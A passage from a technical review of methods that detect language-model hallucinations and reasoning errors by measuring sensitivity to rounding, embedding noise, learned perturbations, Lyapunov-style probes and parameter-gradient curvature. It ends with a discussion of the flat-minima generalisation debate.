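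Most of the increase in divergence with length could arise without small differences compounding. If each token had the same chance of causing the first divergence, and 32% of outputs had diverged by token 64, about 54% would have diverged by token 128, close to the 60% observed. Longer answers may diverge more often mainly because they contain more points where the top two tokens are almost equally likely.

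Differences caused by rounding are also a poor test of the Jacobian norm. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) moved the input to Llama 3.1 8B in directions that its Jacobian stretches by very different amounts. With steps of size 0.1, differences grew roughly as the Jacobian predicted. With steps of $10^{-10}$, they grew by similar amounts in all directions, because rounding inside the network overwhelmed the original change. Most of the smallest steps had no effect, while a few caused sudden jumps.

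They also moved the prompt "The capital of France is" to a point where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. Around that point, they tested a grid of disturbances no larger than $10^{-8}$ in each direction, and neighbouring points gave different top tokens about 16% of the time. The small gap between the leading tokens is a sign that such changes can occur, and measuring it doesn't require a Jacobian.

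### Are diverging runs more often wrong?

None of these studies compares error rates between questions where runs diverged and questions where they agreed. The closest evidence is Yuan and colleagues' accuracy figures for whole test sets. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations was about 1 percentage point on MATH-500, or five questions out of 500. Since over 90% of the answers diverged, most divergences probably did not change whether the final answer was correct, although changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. On AIME'24, a harder set of only 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, or just under three questions.

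When almost every answer diverges, divergence alone is a weak sign that an answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets 15% of questions wrong, 90% of its answers diverge, and every wrong answer is among them. Even in this best case, a detector that flags any divergence would have an AUROC of only 0.56. The position of the first different token might be more informative, since Yuan and colleagues suggest that late divergences have less effect on the answer.

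Disagreement between final answers is much stronger evidence. If a question has one correct answer and two runs give different answers, at least one run must be wrong. Semantic entropy measures this kind of disagreement across sampled answers, and rounding errors are just another source of variation. Neither sampling nor rounding errors can reveal a mistake that every run repeats.

A direct test would also have to compare answers of similar length and confidence. Harder problems may lead to longer answers, which have more opportunities to diverge, so divergence and error could rise together even if sensitivity had nothing to do with the mistakes.

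## Adding noise to embeddings and hidden states

Rounding errors disturb a model by accident. Researchers can also disturb it on purpose, by adding noise to its embeddings or hidden states and recording how much the output moves. This estimates sensitivity without computing a Jacobian. (Others add noise to probe gradients with respect to parameters, or to train flatter models. Here it serves only to score answers.)

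### From noise to a gradient norm

Suppose the output is a single number $f(x)$, such as the log-probability of one token, and we add independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every input coordinate. If the noise is small, the output changes by roughly $g \cdot \varepsilon$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\varepsilon$ the noise. The variances of the separate coordinates add up, so

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x+\varepsilon)] \approx \sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

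For example, if the gradient is $(3, 4)$, its norm is 5. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the variance of the output is $0.0001 \times 25 = 0.0025$, so the output typically moves by 0.05. When there are several outputs, the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian replaces $\lVert g \rVert^2$, as in the image studies.

The formula fails when the noise is large enough to reach points where the gradient is different. For example, the earlier S-shaped curve shows the probability of "Nixon" along the line between the 1960 and 1968 election prompts. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the 1960 prompt along that line, the formula predicts a variance of less than a millionth. The true variance is about 0.2, because 31% of the draws land past the midpoint, where the model answers "Nixon". Those answers aren't errors, because the noise has effectively changed the question.

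Estimating a variance also takes repeated runs. With 20 draws of small noise, the estimate is typically off by about a third.

### Finding the weak step in a chain of reasoning

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, use this variance to find mistakes inside a long answer. They add noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ to the embeddings of every token in the question and the finished response, and the model recomputes the probability of each response token. A token's score is the variance of its log-probability over 20 draws. Each draw needs only one run of the model, because each token's probability depends only on earlier tokens. The method uses these scores directly to predict mistakes, without a trained classifier.

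The second version replaces random noise with a single gradient-based step that moves every embedding coordinate by 0.0001 in the direction that lowers the response's total log-probability. It then scores each token by how much its own log-probability falls.

One of their examples is a puzzle about footballers who swap positions. Llama 3.1 8B began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well. Noise lowered that probability only slightly, to 0.248. Elsewhere the model wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder, when the correct answer was "right". The same kind of noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696. Flagging the least probable tokens first would pick out the harmless "At" before the mistake, but the sensitivity score was higher for the mistake.

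The gradient of a log-probability explains why this is informative. For a chosen token $y$,

$$\nabla \log p_y = (1 - p_y)\left(\nabla z_y - \overline{\nabla z}\right)$$

where $\overline{\nabla z}$ is the average gradient of the other tokens' logits, weighted by their probabilities. The factor $1 - p_y$ depends on confidence alone, and it is about three times larger for "At" than for "left". Since "left" still scored higher, the logits must have responded much more strongly there. In the image studies, nobody had tested whether the logit Jacobian adds information beyond confidence. Here is a case where it does, though Wen and colleagues picked it as an illustration.

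For a broader test, they collected 300 responses containing mistakes for each model on each of two benchmarks, MATH (mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (here, logic puzzles). GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each response, and a human checker agreed in 93.9% of 180 cases. The team ranked sentences by their highest-scoring token and counted how often the first wrong sentence was in the top 10%. Selecting sentences at random would include it slightly more than 10% of the time.

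| Score | Mathematics (Llama / Qwen / Mistral) | Logic (Llama / Qwen / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
| Low token probability | 0.19 / 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.15 |
| Noise in the model's weights | 0.27 / 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.27 / 0.29 / 0.25 |
| Random noise in embeddings | 0.40 / 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.38 / 0.28 |
| Harmful step in embeddings | 0.45 / 0.35 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.40 / 0.35 |

Sentence length alone can't explain random noise's lead. Longer sentences have more chances to contain a high-scoring token, but token probability, scored in the same way, did much worse. Random noise didn't lead in every test. CCP, a probability-based method that discounts synonyms and function words, matched it on Qwen's mathematics at the top-20% cut-off. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, random noise found Qwen3.5-27B's first mistake in 29% of responses and CCP in 30%.

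Every response in this test contained a mistake, so the results show which parts of a bad answer sensitivity flags, but not that it distinguishes bad answers from good ones. Wen and colleagues warn that their scores may not be comparable across questions.

They also looked for correct steps that the model might easily have got wrong. They took 100 responses whose steps were all correct, from questions to which the model often gave different answers. They then regenerated each flagged sentence ten times and counted new errors. Among the top 10% of Llama's mathematics sentences, the riskiest one went wrong 31% of the time when the harmful step chose the sentences, compared with 27% for random noise and 22% for token probability. In one derivation, the model correctly wrote 34, which had a high sensitivity score. When it regenerated the step, it wrote 32 half the time and 38 once in ten. These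 results support the claim that sensitive outputs are likely to change, even when the original was right.

High sensitivity can also mean that a token depends strongly on the preceding text. Wen and colleagues observe that sensitive tokens tend to carry information from earlier steps, unlike function words such as "At". Even a correctly copied number has to depend on the number it copies, so a high score is a reason to inspect a step but doesn't prove that the step is wrong.

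This dependence may explain why the method works poorly for invented facts. When models wrote biographies of celebrities, the two embedding scores detected false claims with AUROCs of about 0.68 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.58 for Mistral. A method that compares several sampled biographies reached 0.778, 0.878 and 0.887 respectively. Wen and colleagues suggest that hallucinated facts are often poorly grounded in the preceding text, so disturbing that text has less effect.

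The score also misses confident mistakes, as the factor $1 - p_y$ implies. In a puzzle about the ages of vehicles, Qwen correctly worked out that the tractor was the second oldest of five, then listed it as the second newest. Several harmless words scored higher than the wrong one.

### What noise adds to sampling

Wen and colleagues keep the text fixed and add tiny noise, whereas Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, add enough to change the final answer. They generate ten answers to each question, each with a different random vector added to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in roughly the top third of the layers. The vector stays the same throughout an answer, so adding it has the same effect as changing constants inside the model. They therefore treat each run as a sample from a set of plausible models, and take disagreement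 among these models as a sign that training has not settled the answer.

The detector is the entropy of the ten final answers. It uses no trained classifier, but the researchers choose the noise size using separate validation data. They count the model as hallucinating on a question if its most common answer is wrong.

Sampled answers can disagree even without added noise, so a fair comparison keeps the temperature at 0.5 and changes only the noise. The table gives AUROCs on GSM8K and TriviaQA.

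| Model | GSM8K, sampling only | GSM8K, with noise | TriviaQA, sampling only | TriviaQA, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 | 0.571 | 0.687 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 | 0.725 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 | 0.785 | 0.759 | 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.740 | 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 | 0.793 | 0.734 | 0.751 |

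For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, sampling accounts for the rise from 0.5 to 0.765, and noise adds another 0.062. On TriviaQA, which is closer to what people usually mean by hallucination, noise adds 0.011 for the same model. Across the six models, the gain from noise on TriviaQA ranges from almost nothing to 0.019. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues suggest that the gain is larger in mathematics because the effects of noise accumulate over a chain of reasoning.

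Part of the gain also depends on tuning. In the main results, they chose a noise level separately for each model and dataset. When they used a single noise setting, scaled to the size of the activations, for Llama-3.2-3B on all three datasets, the gain on GSM8K fell from 0.062 to 0.034.

Adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 improved results on GSM8K, while raising the temperature to 1.0 without noise brought no further improvement, so noise does more than increase randomness. To study noise alone, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so any differences between Llama-2-7B's ten answers came from the noise. Wrong answers tended to have higher entropy than right ones. This entropy had a correlation of 0.58 with the entropy from ordinary sampling, so each accounts for about a third of the variation in the other.

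Shuffling the worked examples in the prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.774 to 0.783, nearly as much as adding noise did. On GSM8K, shuffling slightly lowered the score.

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, interprets the effect of noise in terms of how far a hidden state is from the boundary where the predicted token changes. It reports that, just before the output layer, hidden states from hallucinated answers are closer to this boundary. Its detector measures the distance without adding noise.

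### A learned disturbance with the opposite sign

The noise experiments described so far treat highly sensitive answers as doubtful. In *Shaking to Reveal*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) instead expect truthful answers to be more sensitive than hallucinated ones. They reason that a truthful answer depends on evidence inside the model, which a disturbance can obscure, while a hallucinated answer has little such evidence behind it.

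The method disturbs the model's input by adding a sentence after a finished answer. The language model first writes a short sentence that changes the tone but not the meaning, and a small network then adjusts the sentence's embeddings. The model reads the question and answer twice, once with the added sentence and once without, and each reading ends with a question about whether the answer is true. A second small network, the encoder, converts a middle-layer hidden state from each reading into a vector. The score is $1 - \cos(z, \tilde z)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, $z$ and $\tilde z$.

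Both networks learn from 100 labelled answers. The loss for each answer is

$$\ell_{\text{true}} = \max(0,\ \cos(z,\tilde z) - 0.3), \qquad \ell_{\text{false}} = \max(0,\ 0.7 - \cos(z,\tilde z))$$

Training therefore pushes the vectors apart for true answers and together for false ones. The detector is a trained classifier that outputs a distance, and its success does not show that truthful answers were more sensitive before training.

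The table compares versions of the method on Llama-3-8B. It averages AUROCs over four question-answering datasets.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.754 |
| Fixed sentence instead of a learned one | 0.709 |
| No encoder | 0.658 |
| Ordinary linear probe, no disturbance | 0.717 |

The version without an encoder comes closest to measuring the language model's own sensitivity, but an ordinary linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states, outperforms it. Even this version benefits from a perturbation optimised during training.

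The full method's advantage also depends on how many labels are available. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 0.734 with 100 labels, compared with 0.687 for the linear probe. With 300 labels, the probe scored higher, 0.734 to 0.721. With 512 labels, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.772 and 0.767.

Luo and colleagues tried to test the direction of the effect by swapping the two thresholds, so that 0.7 applied to true answers and 0.3 to false ones. The average AUROC fell to 0.676, and they concluded that their original direction was right. But in the loss above, the swap makes the targets easier to meet without reversing the direction. A true answer with a cosine of 0.9 still has a loss of 0.2, which training can reduce only by moving the vectors apart. A real reversal would reward large shifts for false answers. If it worked equally well, the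 sign of the effect would be a product of training.

### Lyapunov probes

Lyapunov stability theory studies whether a system stays near a resting state after a small push. Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, apply the idea to a language model's hidden states, which they divide into three regions:

- In the stable known region, the model answers correctly and small disturbances do not change the answer.
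- In the stable unknown region, the model consistently says that it doesn't know.
- In the unstable boundary region between them, small disturbances can change the answer abruptly, and hallucinations are most likely.

This scheme has no category for a model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital, because that answer is stable but neither correct nor an admission of ignorance.

The detector is a trained classifier. It takes hidden states $h$ from three layers, together with a number $\delta$ for the size of the disturbance, and returns a confidence $V(h, \delta)$ between 0 and 1 that the answer is correct. For training, Luan and colleagues disturb the inputs by substituting or inserting words and the hidden states by adding Gaussian noise. They set $\delta$ to one minus the cosine similarity between the original and disturbed states. The loss has two parts:

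$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial \delta}\right)\right]$$

The first part, binary cross-entropy, trains the classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, using only undisturbed states. The second part penalises any rise in confidence as $\delta$ grows, and its weight $\lambda$ gradually increases during training.

After training, confidence fell steadily as the disturbance grew, with the average for Llama-3-8B dropping from 0.69 to 0.48. Luan and colleagues take this to confirm that their method captured the model's stability, but the loss would produce the same pattern for any language model. The classifier receives $\delta$ directly, so it could learn a rule such as $V = s(a(h) - \delta)$, where $s$ is an S-shaped function and $a(h)$ is any score for the undisturbed state. Its confidence would then always fall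 as $\delta$ rose, however the language model responded to the disturbance. The ordinary probes are more informative because they had no such constraint, and their confidence rose and fell irregularly.

Results are reported as AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, so values are comparable only within one model and dataset. PopQA asks about entities of varying popularity, CoQA consists of conversations about a passage, and MMLU is the multiple-choice test described earlier.

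| Model and detector | TriviaQA | PopQA | CoQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary probe | 0.788 | 0.608 | 0.807 | 0.793 |
| Llama-3-8B, Lyapunov probe | 0.865 | 0.671 | 0.813 | 0.800 |
| Qwen-3-4B, ordinary probe | 0.745 | 0.644 | 0.883 | 0.874 |
| Qwen-3-4B, Lyapunov probe | 0.795 | 0.640 | 0.890 | 0.875 |

The gains are concentrated in TriviaQA, and the Lyapunov probe does slightly worse on PopQA with Qwen. The average gain over all 16 combinations of four language models and four datasets is 0.023, well below the 6.2% improvement stated in the paper's text.

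The ablations on TriviaQA help to separate the stability loss from the other changes:

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Lyapunov probe | 0.831 | 0.865 | 0.795 | 0.655 |
| Without the stability loss | 0.781 | 0.829 | 0.742 | 0.625 |
| Without disturbed training data | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.799 | 0.657 |
| Hidden states from one layer only | 0.773 | 0.822 | 0.776 | 0.605 |
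| Ordinary probe | 0.760 | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.633 |

The stability loss adds between 0.030 and 0.053. For Llama-3-8B, it accounts for about half of the improvement over the ordinary probe. For Qwen and Falcon, the probe trained without the stability loss is no better than the ordinary one.

Yet removing the disturbed examples lowers performance substantially only for Llama-3-8B. Performance drops slightly for Llama-2 and rises slightly for Qwen and Falcon. Assuming the stability loss stayed in place for that test, the classifier kept its advantage on these three models without data on how their hidden states react to a disturbance. The loss may therefore help mainly as a regulariser, which keeps a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

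Luan and colleagues also trained a probe on TriviaQA and tested it on other datasets. With Llama-3-8B, its AUPRC on PopQA was 0.535, compared with 0.671 for a probe trained on PopQA itself. The transferred probe beat all the methods they compared it with, which were based on the model's probabilities or stated confidence. But they did not report how well an ordinary probe transfers, so the experiment can't show that stability explains the transfer.

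### Comparing an answer with its neighbours

A disturbance can also be a specific edit to the answer. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) uses such edits to correct a problem with untrained detectors. One of these, the hidden score, measures how widely a text's hidden states spread out, and a higher value is supposed to indicate a hallucination. The score is $\frac{1}{m}\log\det(HH^\top)$, where each row of $H$ is one token's hidden state and $m$ is the number of tokens.

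The team wrote sentences such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", made false versions by changing the number, and had Llama 3.1 8B read both. The model did not produce these errors itself, and it may represent its own mistakes differently. For the largest errors, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on the years of historical events and 0.53 on counting repeated words. Pooling the three topics gave an AUROC of only 0.57, because the score differed more between topics than between right and wrong answers.

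To remove the effect of topic, they compared each answer with six altered copies, made by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to its number. If $f$ is the score of the original, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the copies, the normalised score is

$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{s}$$

For the smallest errors in the pooled data, this raised the AUROC of the hidden score from 0.56 to 0.96, and that of a similar score based on attention from 0.55 to 0.89. Neither score uses a trained classifier, but the team reports each one at the best of the model's 32 layers, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

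An example from a talk on the same work shows why the comparison is so effective. Yeats and colleagues add 1 to 11, a wrong answer to "What is 4 × 3?", and get the right answer, 12. One of the six changes in the paper gives the right answer whenever the original is off by 1, 2 or 5, whereas the altered copies of a correct answer are all wrong. For a year that is off by 40, none of the altered copies would be right, and the contrast might be weaker.

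The method measures how much the original's score stands out from its neighbours' scores, relative to their spread, so a correct answer should sit in a dip, with higher scores on either side, rather than in a flat region. A user also needs to know which words to change and what to change them to. That is simple for a number, but a person's name has no obvious equivalent of adding 1.

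## Parameter gradients and curvature as error detectors

Several hallucination detectors use gradients with respect to a model's parameters. The papers behind them link truth with a flat loss surface, which is different from a flat input-output mapping. Because both are called flatness, these papers can be mistaken for evidence that models with a flat mapping are reliable.

Input sensitivity and parameter curvature differ even in a model with a single parameter $w$. If the prediction is $wx$ and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, the slope of the prediction with respect to the input is $w$, while the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameter is $x^2$.

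| Parameter $w$ | Input $x$ | Prediction | Slope in the input | Curvature in the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 9 |

Both rows give the same prediction, but the first has a steep mapping and a flat loss surface, and the second has the reverse.

With many parameters, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the sharpest direction. Moving the parameters a small distance $r$ in that direction from a minimum raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}r^2$, so a large $\lambda_{\max}$ means the minimum is sharp and a small one means it is flat.

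### Flat facts and sharp errors

Liew and colleagues propose that a model stores well-supported facts in flat minima, because training on many different contexts gives it several ways to reach the same answer. They suggest that stubborn hallucinations come from memorising sparse or noisy patterns and sit in sharp minima, while errors that vary from sample to sample sit in unstable regions where the gradient has not reached zero.

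Computing the full Hessian of a large model is impractical, so they designed a cheaper substitute, Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS). It has three steps:

1. The model answers the question at a temperature of 0.1. A separate program finds the main named entity in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan" in a sentence about who directed *Inception*. Only the entity's tokens count towards the loss, and the model's own answer serves as the target.
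2. The method adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the embeddings of the question.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters of the last transformer block, once for the clean question and once for the noisy one.

The score combines the two gradients:

$$S = \lVert g_{\text{clean}} \rVert \cdot \left(1 - \cos(g_{\text{clean}}, g_{\text{noisy}})\right)$$

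The second factor is 0 if the gradients point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. A high score is supposed to indicate a hallucination. The method requires no reference answer or trained classifier.

By definition, stubborn hallucinations keep their output probabilities under small noise, and Liew and colleagues assume that robust facts do too. If so, the mapping from embeddings to probabilities is flat in both cases, and its Jacobian norm can't be used to distinguish them. The argument for EPGS therefore also implies that an ordinary Jacobian norm would miss these errors.

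The gradient can still change direction when the output hardly changes. If the answer is a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the answer's entry. Suppose the answer keeps a probability of 99%, while noise changes the probabilities of two competing tokens from 0.9% and 0.1% to 0.1% and 0.9%. The output is nearly the same, but the cosine similarity between the two gradients is only 0.65. Backpropagation computes the gradients for the last block's parameters from these logit gradients, so EPGS could in principle detect differences that barely show in the output probabilities.

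### Detection results

Liew and colleagues compared EPGS with six other detectors on three models and four datasets. They labelled answers with BERTScore, an embedding-similarity measure. EPGS came first in all 12 model-dataset pairs. On SQuAD with Llama-3-8B, it had an AUROC of 0.7742, and the best alternative, Eigenscore, had 0.6775. Its narrowest lead was on Natural Questions with Llama-2-7B, where it had 0.6951 and the best alternative had 0.6897.

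A test on consistent errors used only questions for which five answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0 agreed closely in meaning.

| Model and dataset | EPGS | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.6976 | 0.6873 (semantic entropy) |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.7373 | 0.6222 (length-normalised entropy) |
| Llama-2-7B, NQ | 0.7023 | 0.6753 (the model's estimate that it is wrong) |
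| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.7187 | 0.6945 (discrete semantic entropy) |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.7816 | 0.6637 (length-normalised entropy) |
| Llama-3-8B, NQ | 0.7656 | 0.7606 (discrete semantic entropy) |

EPGS leads clearly on SQuAD and narrowly elsewhere. The last row also casts doubt on the selection. Discrete semantic entropy depends only on how the sampled answers divide into meanings, so if every set of samples had a single meaning, it would be zero for every question and its AUROC would be 0.5. Its AUROC of 0.7606 means that either the filter kept some questions whose samples disagreed or the detector drew new samples that disagreed. On the stable errors that Tan and colleagues selected, semantic entropy scored only 0.46.

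The filter also differs from the definition in that it selects answers that stay the same under repeated sampling, rather than under noise in the embeddings. Liew and colleagues do not report how much noise changed the output probabilities of their facts and errors, so their claim that the two are equally stable remains an assumption.

The results also depend on the choice of labels. With SQuAD-F1, which measures word overlap, in place of BERTScore, EPGS lost 6 of the 12 general comparisons. On SQuAD with Llama-3-8B, its score fell from 0.7742 to 0.7166, while semantic entropy's rose to 0.7488. Liew and colleagues attribute this to the rigidity of word overlap, but they did not use a judge model, so it is hard to say which ranking is right.

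TruthfulQA should be a demanding test for the hypothesis, because a model may have learned a common misconception from varied contexts, as it would a fact. EPGS scored between 0.658 and 0.699 on this benchmark. It scored 0.010 higher than the model's own estimate that its answer was wrong on Llama-3-8B and 0.011 higher on Mistral-7B, with a wider margin on Llama-2-7B.

### Sharpness or confidence?

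The theory behind EPGS starts by treating noise in the input as a small shift $\nu$ in the last block's parameters. If the gradient is zero at the clean input, the gradient after the shift is roughly the Hessian times $\nu$, so

$$\lVert g_{\text{noisy}} \rVert \lesssim \lambda_{\max}\lVert \nu \rVert$$

However, if the clean gradient were zero, the score would be zero for every answer, because the score is multiplied by that gradient's norm. In practice the gradient is not zero, because training minimises the average loss over a large body of text, which does not require the gradient for any single answer to be zero.

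The clean gradient does reflect confidence. For a single-token answer with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to the logits has a length between $1-p$ and $\sqrt{2}(1-p)$. An answer at 80% therefore has a logit gradient at least 14 times as long as one at 99%. If wrong answers tend to have slightly lower probability than right ones, the first factor of the score will be larger for wrong answers even if the loss surface is equally curved in both cases.

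The inequality is also only an upper bound, so a sharp minimum permits a large gradient after noise but doesn't guarantee one. In the full version of the bound, $\lVert\nu\rVert$ is proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the layers below the last block. A large gradient after noise could therefore come from a steep mapping in those layers rather than a sharp loss surface.

One of the paper's ablations suggests that confidence is not the whole explanation. Liew and colleagues computed the same score from the gradients of the output matrix. For a single-token answer, the norm of these gradients is the length of the logit gradient times the length of the last hidden state, so it follows confidence closely. On SQuAD with Llama-3-8B, this score's AUROC was 0.5474, far below the 0.7742 from the last block. The block's gradients seem to contain information that the output layer's do not, although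 the change in the directional factor may also have contributed to the gap.

A cleaner test would compare EPGS with the probability of the same entity tokens. Length-normalised entropy, one of the paper's baselines, averages over the whole answer, including words such as "was directed by" that EPGS leaves out. Liew and colleagues found that the entity mask alone raised the AUROC on NQ with Llama-2-7B from 0.6127 to 0.6951. The advantage of EPGS over other detectors may therefore come partly from scoring only entity tokens.

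### Noise much larger than the signal

Liew and colleagues write that performance varies by less than 2% across noise levels from 0.001 to 1, but their results for Llama-2-7B vary much more. The second column below compares the length of the noise with that of the original embeddings. Its last value is an extrapolation, because the paper stops at 0.1.

| Noise level | Noise relative to embeddings | TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ |
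|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.7748 | 0.7847 | 0.7568 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.7640 | 0.7381 | 0.7461 |
| 0.1 (default) | 8.5 | 0.7629 | 0.6924 | 0.6951 |
| 1 | about 85 | 0.7561 | 0.7979 | 0.7792 |

On SQuAD, the AUROC falls by 0.09 and then rises by 0.11. The default is the worst of the four settings on SQuAD and NQ, so the team did not choose it to make the method look better. But with swings this large, the detector isn't as stable as the paper claims. The AUROC for Llama-3-8B varies less, by 0.02 to 0.03 on each dataset.

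A more basic problem is that the default noise is too large for the derivation, which relies on a linear approximation that holds for small disturbances. On Llama-3-8B, the noise is 14 times as long as the embeddings. Adding perpendicular noise of that length to a vector leaves it with a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to the original, so little of the question survives. At this setting, EPGS comes closer to comparing the gradients with the question present and with it erased.

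Liew and colleagues interpret the results at high noise as a sign that sharpness is a large-scale feature of the loss surface. A simpler possibility is that the noise contributes little to how the score ranks answers. The norm of the clean gradient is the same at every noise level. If very strong noise makes the two gradients nearly unrelated for all questions, the second factor becomes almost constant and the score ranks answers by the clean norm alone. None of the paper's ablations tests the clean norm by itself.

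Another experiment, which replaced noise with small changes to the prompt, fits this explanation. Adding only a blank space gave an AUROC of 0.8147 on TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.8127 for noise. These comparisons may be unreliable, though, because the results for adding "Please answer this:" match those for adding noise to four decimal places in all six combinations of model and dataset, which looks like a copying error.

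### The Hessian check

The most direct evidence for the curvature hypothesis comes from a small sample of 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors that Liew and colleagues selected from TriviaQA. Llama-3-8B gave every answer in the sample a probability above 80%. They estimated $\lambda_{\max}$ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until it aligns with the direction of sharpest curvature, without writing out the whole matrix.

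The EPGS score had a correlation of 0.855 with sharpness ($\lambda_{\max}$), and the average $\lambda_{\max}$ was 2.5 times as large for errors as for facts. The correlation is strong evidence that the score rises with sharpness in this sample. It doesn't show that sharpness causes the score to separate errors from facts, because both the score and sharpness depend on confidence.

That dependence comes from the softmax. The Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits is $\mathrm{diag}(o) - oo^\top$, the same matrix that makes Jacobian norms shrink for confident predictions. With two tokens, its largest eigenvalue is $2p(1-p)$. If, hypothetically, the facts had a typical probability of 95% and the errors 86%, both above the 80% cut-off, this factor alone would make the errors 2.5 times as sharp. Matching facts and errors by exact probability would show whether any difference in curvature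 remains.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, describe the same effect in classifiers. Once a classifier labels all its training data correctly, scaling up its weights drives both the loss and the measured sharpness towards zero without changing any predictions. They therefore also measured sharpness after rescaling each set of logits to a standard spread. EPGS does not make this correction.

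### The dispute over flat minima

Liew and colleagues take their hypothesis from research on generalisation, where the idea that flat minima produce better models goes back to the 1990s. Some large experiments support that idea. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a comparison by Jiang and colleagues of more than 40 measures, in which sharpness measures best predicted how well a network would do on new data.

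Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a mathematical objection. In a network with ReLU activations, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged, but it changes the Hessian. Take a network with one weight in each layer, $u$ and $v$, which should output 1 for an input of 1. Its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$, and at any minimum with positive weights

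$$\lambda_{\max} = u^2 + v^2$$

The curvature is 2 when $u = v = 1$ and 100.01 when $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, although the network computes the same function in both cases. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian in such a network has an equivalent minimum that is arbitrarily sharp. They also warn that gradients with respect to the input depend on how the input is scaled, as in the earlier example of rescaled embeddings.

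Liew and colleagues reply that they compare answers within one trained model, whose parameters they never rescale. This avoids comparing sharpness between models, but the ranking of answers can still depend on the arbitrary scale of the model's weights. Suppose the loss for one answer has a curvature of 3 along a first-layer weight, and the loss for another has a curvature of 2 along a second-layer weight. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's changes these curvatures to 0.75 and 8, which reverses the order. Transformers allow similar changes inside a single block. For instance, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that one can multiply attention's query weights by a number and divide its key weights by the same number. The reply therefore depends on the empirical claim that ordinary training settles on a scale at which curvature is informative.

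Andriushchenko and colleagues tested such a claim using adaptive sharpness, which moves each weight in proportion to its size and so removes the effect of rescaling. They compared networks trained in different ways for the same task:

- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, sharpness had a correlation with test error that was close to zero or negative.
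- Among 72 image classifiers built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, flatter ones did consistently worse on images unlike the training data.
- Among 50 copies of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was never above 0.04. On one set of unusual sentences, the error rates of these copies ranged from 45% to 95%.

They also trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and found a strong link for ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, but the link disappeared when they pooled the groups. Sharpness mostly followed the learning rate, which helps in some settings and hurts in others.

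Theoretical results are also mixed. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer networks. They proved that flatness implies good generalisation in some settings, but in others some of the flattest possible models generalised badly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that minima found with large datasets perform better than flat minima found with small datasets, even though they look sharp when measured on the small datasets.

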